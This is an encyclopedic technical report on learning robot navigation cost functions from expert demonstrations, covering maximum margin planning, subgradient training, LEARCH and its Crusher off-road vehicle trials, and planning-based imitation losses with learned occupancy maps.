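# Learning cost functions by backpropagating imitation error through a planner

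## Learning a hidden cost from demonstrations of planned behaviour

Learning a cost function by backpropagating imitation error through a planner is a technique from robotics and machine learning. A cost function assigns a number to each state and action. A planner is an algorithm that takes a cost function and a model of the world and returns the behaviour with the lowest total cost it can find. (Much of the literature uses rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.) Engineers normally write the cost function themselves, but this technique learns it from an expert's demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The learner guesses a cost function, plans with it, measures how far the plan departs from the demonstration, and passes that error back through the planner to correct the guess.

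The wider problem of inferring a cost or reward from behaviour has two names. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces "inverse optimal control" to Kalman in 1964 and "inverse reinforcement learning" to Russell in 1998.

Software for a mobile robot usually has a perception half, which works out where the obstacles, slopes and vegetation are, and a planning half, which looks for the lowest-cost path across a map. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, describe engineers writing rules by hand to turn perception into costs, then watching the robot drive to see whether the rules work. The designer generally knows what the robot should do, but getting it to do that means "simultaneously tweaking a large set of knobs", which interact because a planner trades every cost off against every other. An experienced driver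 can't say whether gravel is 1.7 or 2.4 times as bad as tarmac, but can demonstrate a good route by driving it. Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning*, go further and call hand design infeasible for complex tasks, such as driving a car that has to follow lanes and traffic signs.

A learner could skip the cost function and copy the expert's actions directly, which is called behavioural cloning. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) illustrates the drawback with an expert who shows a robot several fast routes across a city. A cloned policy learns to turn right at a particular junction, but this doesn't tell it what to do at a junction the expert never visited. A learner that recovers the expert's preferences, say for roads with higher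 speed limits and fewer stop signs, can plan a sensible route through streets that appear in no demonstration. This advantage depends on recovering the right preferences. If the learner's description of a road omits speed limits, training cannot add them to the cost, and even with a perfect description, many different costs can fit the same behaviour.

### The planning problem

A state $x$ is the information about the present situation that the planner needs to predict the next one. For a simple route planner, the state is the robot's map cell; for a racing car, it includes speed and heading. An action $u$ is a choice available in that state (control engineers say "control" or "input"). The dynamics are the rule $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$ that gives the next state, and they are deterministic when the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

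The deterministic shortest-path problem is to find the actions that lead from a start state to a goal state at the lowest total cost, with no fixed limit on the number of steps. "Shortest" is a historical term for "lowest-cost". When Ratliff and colleagues plan with A\*, a standard search algorithm, they require every cost to be strictly positive. Otherwise a route could keep lowering its total cost by repeating a loop.

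There is a second way to write the total cost, and most of the mathematics in this subject leans on it. For a route $\tau$, let $\mu_\tau(x,u)$ be the number of times the route takes action $u$ in state $x$. These are the visitation counts. The total is then an inner product of two long vectors, one holding the costs and the other the counts:

$$C(\tau) = \sum_{x,u} c(x,u)\,\mu_\tau(x,u) = c^\top \mu_\tau$$

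For a fixed route, raising the cost of one state-action pair by a small amount raises the route's total cost by that amount times the number of times the route uses that pair. Changing the cost of a pair the route never uses does not affect the total.

The learner computes costs from features, which are measurable properties such as surface type or slope, because a separate cost learned for each cell of one map would be useless on the next. The simplest cost is a weighted sum, $c(x,u) = w^\top \phi(x,u)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ holds the weights to learn. Newer systems replace the weighted sum with a neural network with parameters $\theta$. In both cases, a modest set of learned parameters determines the costs everywhere.

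The cost-to-go $Q(x,u)$ is the lowest total cost of reaching the goal after taking action $u$ in state $x$, including the cost of $u$. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a small map whose goal is point h. From point e, the robot can go straight to h at a cost of 8, or move to point f at a cost of 2, from which the best remaining route costs 5. So $Q$ is 8 for the direct move and 7 for the detour. If the cost of a distant street rises, the cost-to-go at e may change even though e's immediate surroundings stay the same, so distant parts of the map can influence the next action.

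A perfectly rational expert would always take the detour. Real experts are sloppier, and a common model of them is the Boltzmann policy, which picks actions at random but favours the cheap ones:

$$\pi(u \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-Q(x,u)/\alpha)}{\sum_{u'} \exp(-Q(x,u')/\alpha)}$$

A higher temperature $\alpha$ makes the expert more likely to deviate from the lowest-cost action. At point e, the probability of taking the detour is over 99.99% at a temperature of 0.1, about 73% at 1, and about 52% at 10, which is barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues use this policy to model an expert who knows the cost-to-go but does not always act on it. The policy is also mathematically convenient because its probabilities change smoothly with $Q$, whereas a policy that always takes the lowest-cost action can switch abruptly from one action to another.

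### The training loop

The rest of the report uses a toy example. A map has three routes from start to goal, over road and grass. The cost of a route is $w_{road}$ times its number of road cells plus $w_{grass}$ times its number of grass cells. The start and goal cells are left out because every route includes them. The expert takes route A. The learner's first guess is $w = (1, 2)$, so a grass cell costs twice as much as a road cell.

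| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | Cells shared with A | Cost at w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (expert) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Route A is the longest of the three, so the expert evidently minds grass a good deal, and the learner has underestimated how much.

In each turn of the loop, the learner first converts features to costs, here assigning 1 to each road cell and 2 to each grass cell. The planner adds up the costs along each route and returns C, the lowest-cost route, with a total of 5. The learner then computes an imitation loss, which measures how far C departs from the demonstration. If the loss counts the planned cells that the expert did not use, it is 2. In the backward half of the loop, the learner calculates how changing the costs would affect the loss, and from that how changing the weights would affect it. It moves the weights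 a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the planner runs again. If the weights reach $(1, 4)$, the routes cost 6, 10 and 7, the planner returns A, and the loss is zero.

In a realistic system, the first step is more complex. Wang and colleagues built a system that uses laser and camera readings to continually update a map of how likely each cell is to be road, sidewalk, building and so on. A neural network then computes the costs from that map. The error propagates back through the cost network and into the parameters of the map-making stage.

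The backward half is the chain rule with three factors:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\text{plan}} \cdot \frac{\partial\,\text{plan}}{\partial c} \cdot \frac{\partial c}{\partial \theta}$$

The same decomposition appears in *VIGOR-MPC* (2026), where a network sets the cost parameters of a model predictive controller (a planner that plans some way ahead, carries out the first action and then replans). The left factor follows directly from the formula for the loss, and ordinary backpropagation through the network gives the right one. The middle factor, the derivative of the plan with respect to the costs, is the hard one to compute because the plan is the output of a search or optimisation procedure.

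With the road weight fixed at 1 on the toy map, the planner returns B (loss 4) when the grass weight is below 1, C (loss 2) when it is between 1 and 3, and A (loss 0) when it is above 3. The loss is therefore a step function of the grass weight. At the learner's guess of 2 its derivative is exactly zero, so plain gradient descent would leave the weights at $(1, 2)$ and the planner would keep choosing the wrong route. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu, 2012) describes the mapping from cost parameters to policies in general as "both nonsmooth and highly redundant". It is redundant because many settings of the parameters produce the same policy.

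Unlike the route itself, the cost of the lowest-cost route changes without jumps as the grass weight varies. As the weight rises past 1 and then 3, the cost climbs continuously and only its slope changes abruptly. A learner can use subgradients as slopes at these kinks.

For planners of continuous motion, the difficulty is computing the derivative efficiently. When a planner outputs a smooth curve, a slight change in the costs normally shifts the curve slightly, and a derivative exists under fairly standard conditions. *lapanda* (Chen, Nie and colleagues, 2026) identifies computing this sensitivity of the plan to the parameters as the main computational challenge of the whole scheme. *TurboMPC* (Bravo-Palacios, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to do it. One backpropagates through every iteration that the solver performed, which can be slow and use a lot of memory. The other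 differentiates the equations that the finished plan satisfies, which requires solving one linear system.

### Errors in actions, routes and trajectories

The word "error" has been doing a lot of work, and the method depends heavily on what it means.

An action error scores each decision separately. For each state in the demonstration, Wang and colleagues compute the cost-to-go $Q$ of every available action, turn these values into Boltzmann probabilities, and use $-\log \pi(u^* \mid x)$ as the loss, where $u^*$ is the expert's action. At point e of the textbook map, with a temperature of 1, the loss would be about 0.31 if the expert took the detour and about 1.31 if the expert went straight. Because the loss depends on the planner only through $Q$, the learner can differentiate a cost instead of a route, which changes in jumps. However, the planner restarts from each of the expert's states,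 so the loss doesn't account for where the learner would have ended up after its own mistake.

A route error compares complete plans. Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the states that the planner visits and the teacher did not, which gives 2 for route C and 4 for route B. They found that a smoothed count, under which paths close to the teacher's are also acceptable, did somewhat better. Route errors and action errors can disagree sharply. A wrong turn at a fork is one bad action, but it may put every later cell off the teacher's route. A planner may also take a different street for one block and then rejoin the teacher's route, which hardly matters if you care about the whole journey.

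With continuous trajectories, a plan is a list of real-valued positions, speeds and controls, and the error is usually the squared distance from the expert's list. In *ZipMPC* (2025), the expert is a planner with a long horizon, and the learner is a planner with a shorter one. The loss is the mean squared difference between the two plans over the steps they both cover. If a car drives half a metre to the left of the demonstration, the error is small and can be reduced gradually, which isn't possible with a route over discrete cells.

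### From 2006 to the current solvers

This line of work began in 2006, when Ratliff and colleagues learned costs for the route planning of outdoor robots, keeping fast existing planners such as A\* inside the training loop. In work first published in 2007, Neu and Csaba Szepesvári used gradients to find a reward whose optimal policy matches the expert's. In 2016 Tamar and colleagues introduced value iteration networks, which approximate a planning algorithm with a stack of neural-network layers so that standard software can differentiate the planner automatically. Wang and colleagues returned to A\*, arguing that such networks update every state on the map when only a few matter. A second line of work came from numerical optimisation. Chen and colleagues date its start to OptNet in 2017, which placed an optimisation problem inside a neural network as a layer. Solvers for particular families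 of problems followed: mpc.pytorch in 2018 for control with simple limits on the inputs, CVXPYLayers in 2019 for convex problems, and Theseus in 2022 for nonlinear least squares. SafePDP in 2021 and the 2025 version of acados addressed control problems with general constraints. Of the 2026 solvers, *TurboMPC* runs entirely on graphics processors and, in its developers' simulations, was up to 15 times faster than differentiable solvers on ordinary processors and up to 58 times faster than earlier ones on graphics hardware. *lapanda* handles general nonconvex constraints without building the large matrices that other solvers factorise. The older approach of differentiating through a planner's own steps is still in use. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) plans by sampling many candidate motions and repeatedly shifting weight towards the low-cost ones,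 then backpropagates the imitation loss through all of those rounds to the network that sets the cost weights.

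## Maximum margin planning and its subgradient method

The imitation loss changes in jumps, so Ratliff and colleagues built maximum margin planning (2006) on the cost of the lowest-cost route, which changes continuously. The learner compares the cost of the expert's route with those of the alternatives and adjusts the weights until the expert's route clearly has the lowest cost.

### A margin that grows with the loss

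Ratliff and colleagues require the expert's route to cost less than any other by a margin, which is larger for routes that depart further from the demonstration. If the expert's route only had to cost no more than any other, weights of zero would satisfy the requirement, because every route would then cost nothing.

Let $F$ be the matrix with one column for each state-action pair, holding that pair's features $\phi(x,u)$. For a route with visitation counts $\mu$, the product $F\mu$ lists the total features along the route (on the toy map, its numbers of road and grass cells), and $w^\top F\mu$ is its total cost. A vector $\ell$ assigns each state-action pair a loss, which is zero on the demonstrated route and larger elsewhere, so $\ell^\top\mu$ is the loss of the whole route. Writing $\mu_E$ for the expert's counts, the constraint is

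$$w^\top F\mu_E \;\le\; w^\top F\mu - \ell^\top \mu \qquad \text{for every route } \mu$$

On the toy map the loss counts off-route cells, so route A must cost at least 4 less than B and at least 2 less than C. The planner already returned A with the weights $(1, 4)$, but they fail this test because A costs 6 and C costs only 7. The weights $(1, 5)$ pass. The margin adds robustness: a route close to the expert's only needs to cost slightly more, but a very bad route should cost so much more that a modest error in the costs won't make the planner choose it on a new map.

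Something also has to hold down the scale of the weights. If the expert's route is cheaper than another by a hundredth, multiplying all the weights by 1,000 turns that lead into 10 without changing any plan, and the margin means nothing. The learner therefore looks for the smallest weights that satisfy the constraints. Since demonstrations can conflict, there may be no weights that satisfy all of them, so each demonstration $i$ gets a slack variable $\zeta_i$ that permits a violation at a price:

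$$\min_{w,\zeta}\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \zeta_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top F_i\mu_i \le \min_{\mu}\{w^\top F_i\mu - \ell_i^\top\mu\} + \zeta_i \;\text{ for each } i$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $\mu_i$ holds the expert's counts in demonstration $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. The minimum on the right replaces a very large number of constraints, one per route, because if the margin holds for the route that comes closest to violating it, it holds for all of them.

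Ratliff and colleagues show how to turn this into a quadratic program, which has a quadratic objective and linear constraints. They add a variable $v_x$ for each state and require $v_x \le w^\top\phi(x,u) - \ell(x,u) + v_{x'}$ for every action $u$ leading from $x$ to $x'$, with $v = 0$ at the goal. The largest value of $v$ that these constraints allow at the start equals the minimum over routes. Each demonstration adds one constraint per state-action pair, or about eight million on a map of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with eight moves from each cell. In a workshop paper of the same year, *Subgradient Methods for Maximum Margin Structured Learning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich judged it impractical to solve such a program directly. A\* can find a route across the same map quickly, so they looked for a training method that only needed to call the planner.

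### Putting the planner inside the loss

At the solution, each slack variable is exactly as large as the violation it covers, since anything larger would add to the objective for no benefit. The violation can therefore take the slack variable's place in the objective, and the constraints disappear:

$$R(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big( w^\top F_i\mu_i - \min_{\mu}\,(w^\top F_i - \ell_i^\top)\,\mu \Big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$$

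The term in large brackets is a hinge loss, a penalty that is zero when the margin holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation. It can't be negative because the minimum is taken over candidate routes that include the expert's own, which has zero loss.

Finding that minimum, called loss-augmented planning, is an ordinary planning problem in which each state-action pair has cost $w^\top\phi(x,u) - \ell(x,u)$. Subtracting the loss lowers the cost of cells off the expert's route, which makes the planner more likely to leave that route during training. Weights that keep the planner on the route anyway give it a lower cost than the alternatives, by a margin, once the loss term is removed.

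The hinge loss is a surrogate loss, meaning a loss with useful slopes that the learner minimises in place of the one it cares about. The substitution is legitimate because the hinge loss is never smaller than the imitation loss. To see this, suppose the planner returns $\hat\mu$ when it uses the ordinary costs. The route $\hat\mu$ costs no more than the expert's, and it is also one of the candidates in the loss-augmented minimum, so

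$$w^\top F\mu_E - \min_\mu (w^\top F - \ell^\top)\mu \;\ge\; w^\top F\mu_E - w^\top F\hat\mu + \ell^\top\hat\mu \;\ge\; \ell^\top\hat\mu$$

Reducing the hinge loss to zero therefore reduces the imitation loss to zero too. At the learner's first guess on the toy map, $w = (1, 2)$, the hinge loss is 4 and the imitation loss is 2.

$R$ is also convex, so every local minimum is global. For any fixed route, cost minus loss is a linear function of the weights. The minimum of several linear functions is concave, and subtracting a concave function from a linear one gives a convex function. If a neural network computes the costs, they are no longer linear in the learned parameters and this argument fails.

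### Differentiating a maximum or a minimum

$R$ has kinks at weights where two routes tie in the loss-augmented plan, and at a kink there is no ordinary gradient. A subgradient takes its place. For a convex function $h$, a vector $g$ is a subgradient at $w$ if

$$h(w') \ge h(w) + g^\top(w' - w) \qquad \text{for all } w'$$

A vector $g$ is a subgradient of a convex function $h$ at $w$ if the flat surface through $h(w)$ with slope $g$ never rises above the function. Where $h$ is smooth, the gradient is the only subgradient, but at a kink there are many. For example, $|x|$ has slope $-1$ to the left of zero and $+1$ to the right, and every number from $-1$ to $1$ is a subgradient at zero.

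To find a subgradient of a maximum, the learner finds the maximiser and differentiates as though it were fixed. Let $h(w) = \max_y s_y(w)$, where each $s_y$ is convex and differentiable, let $y^*$ be a maximiser at $w$, and let $g = \nabla s_{y^*}(w)$. Then for any other point $w'$,

$$h(w') \;\ge\; s_{y^*}(w') \;\ge\; s_{y^*}(w) + g^\top(w' - w) \;=\; h(w) + g^\top(w' - w)$$

The first inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as any of its members, the second because $s_{y^*}$ is convex, and the equality because $y^*$ is the maximiser at $w$. So $g$ is a subgradient of $h$.

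Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, so the rule also applies to planners. With the road weight fixed at 1 on the toy map, the lowest cost rises by 2 per unit of grass weight while B is the optimal route, by 1 while C is optimal, and by 0 once A is optimal. These slopes are the numbers of grass cells on the three routes.

Applied to $R$, the rule gives

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n F_i\,(\mu_i - \mu_i^*) + \lambda w$$

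where $\mu_i^*$ holds the counts of the loss-augmented plan. The first part is the demonstrated feature counts minus the planned ones. Moving against $g$ lowers the cost of features that the expert uses more than the planner does, and raises the cost of features that the planner uses more.

The learner doesn't need to work out how the plan would change if the costs changed, which was the difficult middle factor in the previous section's chain rule. It runs the planner once, holds the returned route fixed, and computes the counts along it. If two routes tie, the learner can use either. Boyd's lecture slides on subgradients give the full set of subgradients at such a point as all weighted averages of the tied gradients, but the method needs only one.

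### The algorithm, step by step

Ratliff and colleagues start with all weights at zero and repeat the following steps a fixed number of times.

1. For each demonstration, compute the cost of every state-action pair from its features and subtract its loss.
2. Run the planner on each altered map, and record the visitation counts of the route it returns.
3. Compute $g$ from the formula above.
4. Replace $w$ with $w - \alpha_t g$, where $\alpha_t$ comes from a list of step sizes chosen in advance.
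5. If the new weights break a constraint, project them back, for example to the nearest weights that satisfy it.

On the toy map, the method starts from the first guess $w = (1, 2)$, with a constant step of 0.1 and no preference for small weights ($\lambda = 0$). Subtracting the losses of 0, 4 and 2 from the ordinary costs of A, B and C leaves 6, 2 and 3, so the loss-augmented planner returns B instead of C. The expert's feature counts are $(6, 0)$ and B's are $(2, 2)$, so the subgradient is $(4, -2)$. The step reduces the road weight by 0.4 and raises the grass weight by 0.2, which gives $w = (0.6, 2.2)$.

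The ordinary costs of routes A, B and C are now 3.6, 5.6 and 4.0, so A has the lowest cost. But training continues because A's cost is only 2 below B's, where the margin requires 4, and only 0.4 below C's, where it requires 2.

| Weights (road, grass) | A, B, C after subtracting the loss | Route returned | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 6, 2, 3 | B | 4 |
| (0.6, 2.2) | 3.6, 1.6, 2.0 | B | 2 |
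| (0.2, 2.4) | 1.2, 1.2, 1.0 | C | 0.2 |
| (0.1, 2.5), after projection | 0.6, 1.2, 0.8 | A | 0 |

The last row needed the projection. The step from $(0.2, 2.4)$ landed on $(-0.1, 2.5)$, which gives driving on road a negative cost. With a floor of 0.1 on each weight, the projection raises the road weight to 0.1 and leaves the grass weight at 2.5.

On a full map, the constraint applies to the cost of every state-action pair, and Ratliff and colleagues use an approximate projection that repeatedly corrects the worst violation. During training, A\* plans with the discounted costs, so the floor must be higher than the largest loss. This complication doesn't arise on the toy map because its three routes contain no loops. Engineers can also use the projection to build in what they already know, such as a rule that one kind of terrain must cost at least twice as much as another.

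### What the theory guarantees

The subgradient method doesn't lower the objective at every step, as gradient descent does on a smooth function when the step is small enough, so Ratliff and colleagues avoid calling it "subgradient descent". Davenport (2020) points out in lecture notes on nonsmooth optimisation that the objective can rise even if the learner starts at the optimum, because the step size is fixed in advance and the chosen subgradient there may not be zero.

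The toy map shows this when $R$ includes a penalty on large weights. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the floor of 0.1, the minimum of $R$ is 0.265, at $w = (0.1, 2.3)$, where A and C tie in the loss-augmented plan. If the planner returns A, the penalty reduces the grass weight to 2.277, which violates the margin. If it returns C, the step increases the grass weight to 2.377, which is more than necessary. In both cases $R$ rises to about 0.283.

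Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich warn in *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (2007) that the method can settle at a point that isn't optimal if it uses a line search, which picks the step that lowers the objective most along each direction. The lecture slides *Subgradient methods* give an example due to Wolfe, a function that falls without limit in one direction. Steepest descent with an exact line search still converges to the origin, a kink where the function is zero.

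Steps fixed in advance avoid that trap, and they make progress of another kind. Let $w^*$ be the optimum. Projection never moves the weights further from $w^*$, so expanding the square gives

$$\|w_{t+1} - w^*\|^2 \le \|w_t - w^*\|^2 - 2\alpha_t\, g^\top(w_t - w^*) + \alpha_t^2\|g\|^2$$

By the definition of a subgradient, $g^\top(w_t - w^*)$ is at least $R(w_t) - R(w^*)$, which is positive away from the optimum. If the step is small enough, the middle term is larger in magnitude than the last term, and the weights get closer to $w^*$ even if the objective rises. Near the optimum, the middle term shrinks, but the last term need not, because subgradients need not approach zero near a kink.

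The preference for small weights strengthens the middle term, because it makes $R$ curve upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. Suppose that every subgradient has length at most $C$ and that the step is constant, with $\alpha \le 1/\lambda$. Then

$$\|w_t - w^*\|^2 \le (1 - \alpha\lambda)^t\,\|w_0 - w^*\|^2 + \frac{\alpha C^2}{\lambda}$$

The first term shrinks by a constant factor per step, which is linear convergence. The second term never shrinks, so the theorem only guarantees that the weights reach a neighbourhood of the optimum with radius $\sqrt{\alpha C^2/\lambda}$. On the toy map, with $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$ and $C$ about 4.5, that radius is 4.5, and the learner's first guess was already within 1 of the optimum. A step size of 0.001 cuts the radius to 0.45, but then the first term shrinks by only 0.01% per step. The bound is a worst case, and the actual run reached zero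 hinge loss in three steps.

A diminishing step, $\alpha_t = r/t$ for some constant $r$, removes the leftover term. The weights then converge to the optimum itself, but sublinearly, so each further gain in accuracy takes longer than the last.

The method also has a guarantee for online learning, in which the robot plans a route on each new map, sees the expert's route, and takes one step of size $1/(t\lambda)$. Suppose that the features in each state have length at most 1, and that a single weight vector $w^*$ would have met every margin on all $n$ maps. With a suitable $\lambda$, the total imitation loss over the $n$ maps then grows no faster than $\|w^*\|\sqrt{n(1+\ln n)}$. The bound on the average loss per map therefore falls, by a factor of about 7 between 100 maps and 10,000. If no such weights exist, the 2007 paper adds the total hinge loss of the best fixed weights to the bound, so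 the regret, the learner's excess over that total, grows sublinearly. Neither bound depends on the size of the maps. Ratliff and colleagues credit the loss-scaled margin for this, and say that a loss treating all wrong routes as equally wrong would give a much weaker bound that grows with the size of the domain. The right $\lambda$ depends on $n$ and on the length of $w^*$, neither of which is usually known in advance.

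All of this assumes that the planner finds the true optimum. For planners that only come within a known factor of it, Ratliff and colleagues proved that the resulting vector still nearly satisfies the definition of a subgradient. They also proved that the online method tolerates small errors in its subgradients. But the second proof doesn't cover the kind of errors that an approximate planner produces, so the two results together don't guarantee that the online method works with such a planner.

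### The first experiments

In 2006 Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on maps divided into square cells, using A\* as the planner and allowing moves to any of the eight neighbouring cells. They squared each hinge term and scaled it by the length of the demonstration, which leaves the objective convex.

One test used a satellite image. The features were five colour classes and blurred copies of them, so each cell's features also reflected its surroundings. The researchers trained the system twice, each time on a single drawn path, first one that kept to a road and then one that went through the trees. On a part of the image not used in training, A\* followed the road with the costs learned from the first path and kept to the trees with those from the second. The test covers only one region, but it shows the effect of the training path clearly because the image, features and planner were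 the same both times.

The other test used laser readings from a helicopter sweep, summarised as elevation, reflectance, colour and local shape. The learned routes often matched the desired ones on held-out terrain. Where they didn't, they still kept to roads and avoided buildings and grass.

The researchers also trained a next-action classifier on the same data, which predicted the robot's next cell from the features of its current cell and the distance and direction to the goal. It typically picked the right cell 70 to 85% of the time, but its routes were poor. If errors were independent, a classifier that is right 85% of the time would get 20 moves in a row right only about 4% of the time. It also has no planner to bring it back on course after a mistake.

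A stronger baseline was a regression trained on regions hand-labelled as low, medium or high cost. The labeller knew the planner well and had already seen the cost maps that maximum margin planning produced. The regression's maps looked right, but the routes planned on them were significantly worse. Looking at a cost map is evidently a poor way to judge it, because the planner's routes depend on ratios between costs, which are hard to see.

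### LEARCH: fitting a regressor to the corrections

A weighted sum of features is limited by the quality of those features. *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, an overview of the project by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, lists feature selection among roboticists' most common complaints about machine learning. Their answer was LEARCH ("learning to search"), which Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell set out in full in *Learning to Search* in 2009.

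LEARCH keeps the loss-augmented planner and changes what happens after it. The derivative of the hinge loss with respect to the cost of a single state-action pair is the expert's count for that pair minus the planner's. So each planning run produces a set of suggestions about where in feature space the cost should move. Feature vectors on the planned route get the target $+1$ (raise the cost here), and those on the expert's route get $-1$ (lower it here). An ordinary regression algorithm, such as a linear model, a small neural network or a regression tree, fits a function $h_t$ to these targets and so extends the suggestions to terrain on neither route. LEARCH then adds a fraction of that function to the logarithm of the cost:

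$$\log c_{t+1} = \log c_t + \alpha_t h_t, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad c_{t+1} = c_t\, e^{\alpha_t h_t}$$

On the toy map at $w = (1, 2)$, the loss-augmented planner returns B, which has two road cells and two grass cells. Road gets two targets of $+1$ from B and six of $-1$ from A, for an average of $-0.5$. Grass gets two targets of $+1$. With a step of 0.5, the road cost falls from 1 to 0.78 and the grass cost rises from 2 to 3.30. Route A now costs 4.7, C costs 5.6 and B costs 8.2.

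Each update multiplies the cost by a positive number, so costs stay positive without a projection. Repeated multiplication also lets costs spread over a much wider range, which suits terrain where a cliff should cost far more than a meadow. The simplest version uses linear regression, so that $c = e^{w^\top\phi}$. In the original method, a feature measured on a scale ten times larger tends to dominate the cost, and this version corrects that.

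The theory is less complete than for the linear method. Ratliff and colleagues prove that the exact update has a component in the downhill direction, but the fitted regressor only approximates that update. They leave open when the approximation works well.

The exponential form clearly outperformed the linear one in a deliberately hard test, where the only features were blurred copies of a greyscale satellite image. The linear method learned an almost uniform cost map, and its planner took the shortest path. The exponential version learned to imitate the expert on held-out terrain within six iterations. It also reached a much lower objective value within 20 iterations than the linear method did in 300.

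Two smaller studies applied LEARCH to robots choosing a single pose. One predicted which of 961 candidate positions a four-legged robot should step to next, using examples that an operator produced by driving the robot over rough ground. The other chose among 2,496 hand configurations for grasping an object. It had only 23 examples, so the researchers held out one at a time and trained on the other 22. The predictions looked sensible in both studies, but the evidence consists of images and doesn't include success rates on a physical robot.

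A human demonstration may not be optimal under any positive costs. Suppose an expert takes 12 cells to cross a uniform field of grass that the planner can cross in 10. No positive cost for grass makes the longer path optimal, so every update lowers that cost further, which can undo the increases from demonstrations that avoid grass. Dividing each path's counts by its length makes their contributions to the update cancel in this case. LEARCH can also treat the demonstration as approximate and aim for the cheapest path within a narrow corridor around it. Both changes reduced the loss on held-out paths, as long as the corridor was not too wide. The corridor makes the objective non-convex, but the researchers found the solutions satisfactory when they trained on more than a few examples.

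### Trials on the Crusher vehicle

The largest tests used Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle in a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. Bagnell, Bradley and colleagues (2010), in *Learning for Autonomous Navigation*, describe the task as driving safely and as fast as possible through waypoints 0.2 to 2 km apart in rough terrain. Before a run, Crusher received a cost map computed from satellite images and aerial laser scans. Engineers had been tuning the formula for this map by hand, usually for several days per site. With LEARCH, an operator drew example paths on the aerial image instead.

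The paths from Crusher's planner could cross cells at any angle, so the visitation counts used in training had to record the distance travelled within each cell. The planner also averaged costs over an area around the vehicle, so the counts had to cover the same area.

A team member who had not worked on the cost maps drew a set of test paths for a site of about 60 square kilometres. The average loss on these paths was 0.675 with the engineered map and 0.551 with the learned one, a reduction of 18%. The researchers also ran tests at two sites, several months apart, in which they drove Crusher over the same course with different maps.

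| Course and prior map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1, engineered | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, engineered | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no prior map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove 2 to 3% further but incurred 23% less total cost on the first course and 15% less on the second. It also drove faster, which suggests easier ground. On the second course, the engineered map led Crusher into a worse spot than any it met with no map. However, the comparison covers only two courses, and the costs come from Crusher's onboard perception system, which engineers had tuned over several years. That system only estimates risk, though it uses much finer data than the overhead maps and had no part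 in training them.

The field tests covered more distance than the controlled comparison. *High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) reported more than 300 km of autonomous driving. LEARCH became the default way of producing Crusher's overhead maps in 2007 and 2008. *Perceptual Interpretation for Autonomous Navigation through Dynamic Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2009) then extended the method to the vehicle's onboard sensors. By the time of that paper, Crusher had driven more than 600 km with the LEARCH overhead maps while the sponsor monitored it. A map built from onboard sensors is incomplete and changes as the vehicle moves, so a demonstrated turn may reflect what the sensors had detected at that moment and look senseless on the finished map.

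## Backpropagating action errors through shortest-path search

To cope with a map that is still incomplete, Wang, Dhiman and Atanasov (2020), in *Learning Navigation Costs from Demonstration in Partially Observable Environments*, plan again at every step of a demonstration, using only what the sensors have detected so far. For each recorded step, their system does the following:

1. It updates the map with the latest sensor readings.
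2. It converts the map into a cost for every state-action pair.
3. It searches backwards from the goal to find the cost-to-go $Q$ of each action available to the robot.
4. It turns these values into Boltzmann probabilities, and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the expert's action as the loss.
5. It passes the error back through the search, the costs and the map, and adjusts the learned parameters.

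### From sensor readings to costs

The sensor in the first experiments is a simulated lidar, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each of 72 beams. The method takes the robot's own position as given. For each map cell $j$, the system stores the log-odds that something occupies it:

$$h_j = \log\frac{P(\text{occupied})}{P(\text{free})}$$

Zero means even odds. Log-odds are convenient because Bayes' rule combines independent pieces of evidence by adding them. If every cell starts at even odds and beam $k$ returns a distance $z_k$, each cell along the beam receives the increment

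$$\Delta h_j = \begin{cases}\psi_k\,(d_j - z_k) & \text{if } d_j - z_k \le \epsilon\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance from the robot to the cell, $\psi_k$ is a learned parameter and $\epsilon$ is a cut-off. Suppose $\psi_k = 2$. A cell one unit in front of the obstacle gets an increment of $-2$, which lowers its probability of being occupied from 50% to 12%, and a second identical reading lowers it to 2%. A cell just past the measured distance gets a positive increment. Cells further back keep their old values, since the obstacle hides them from the beam.

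Nobody has to label cells as free or occupied for training. The system learns $\psi_k$ from the imitation loss alone, because a bad map produces bad costs, which give the expert's actions low probability.

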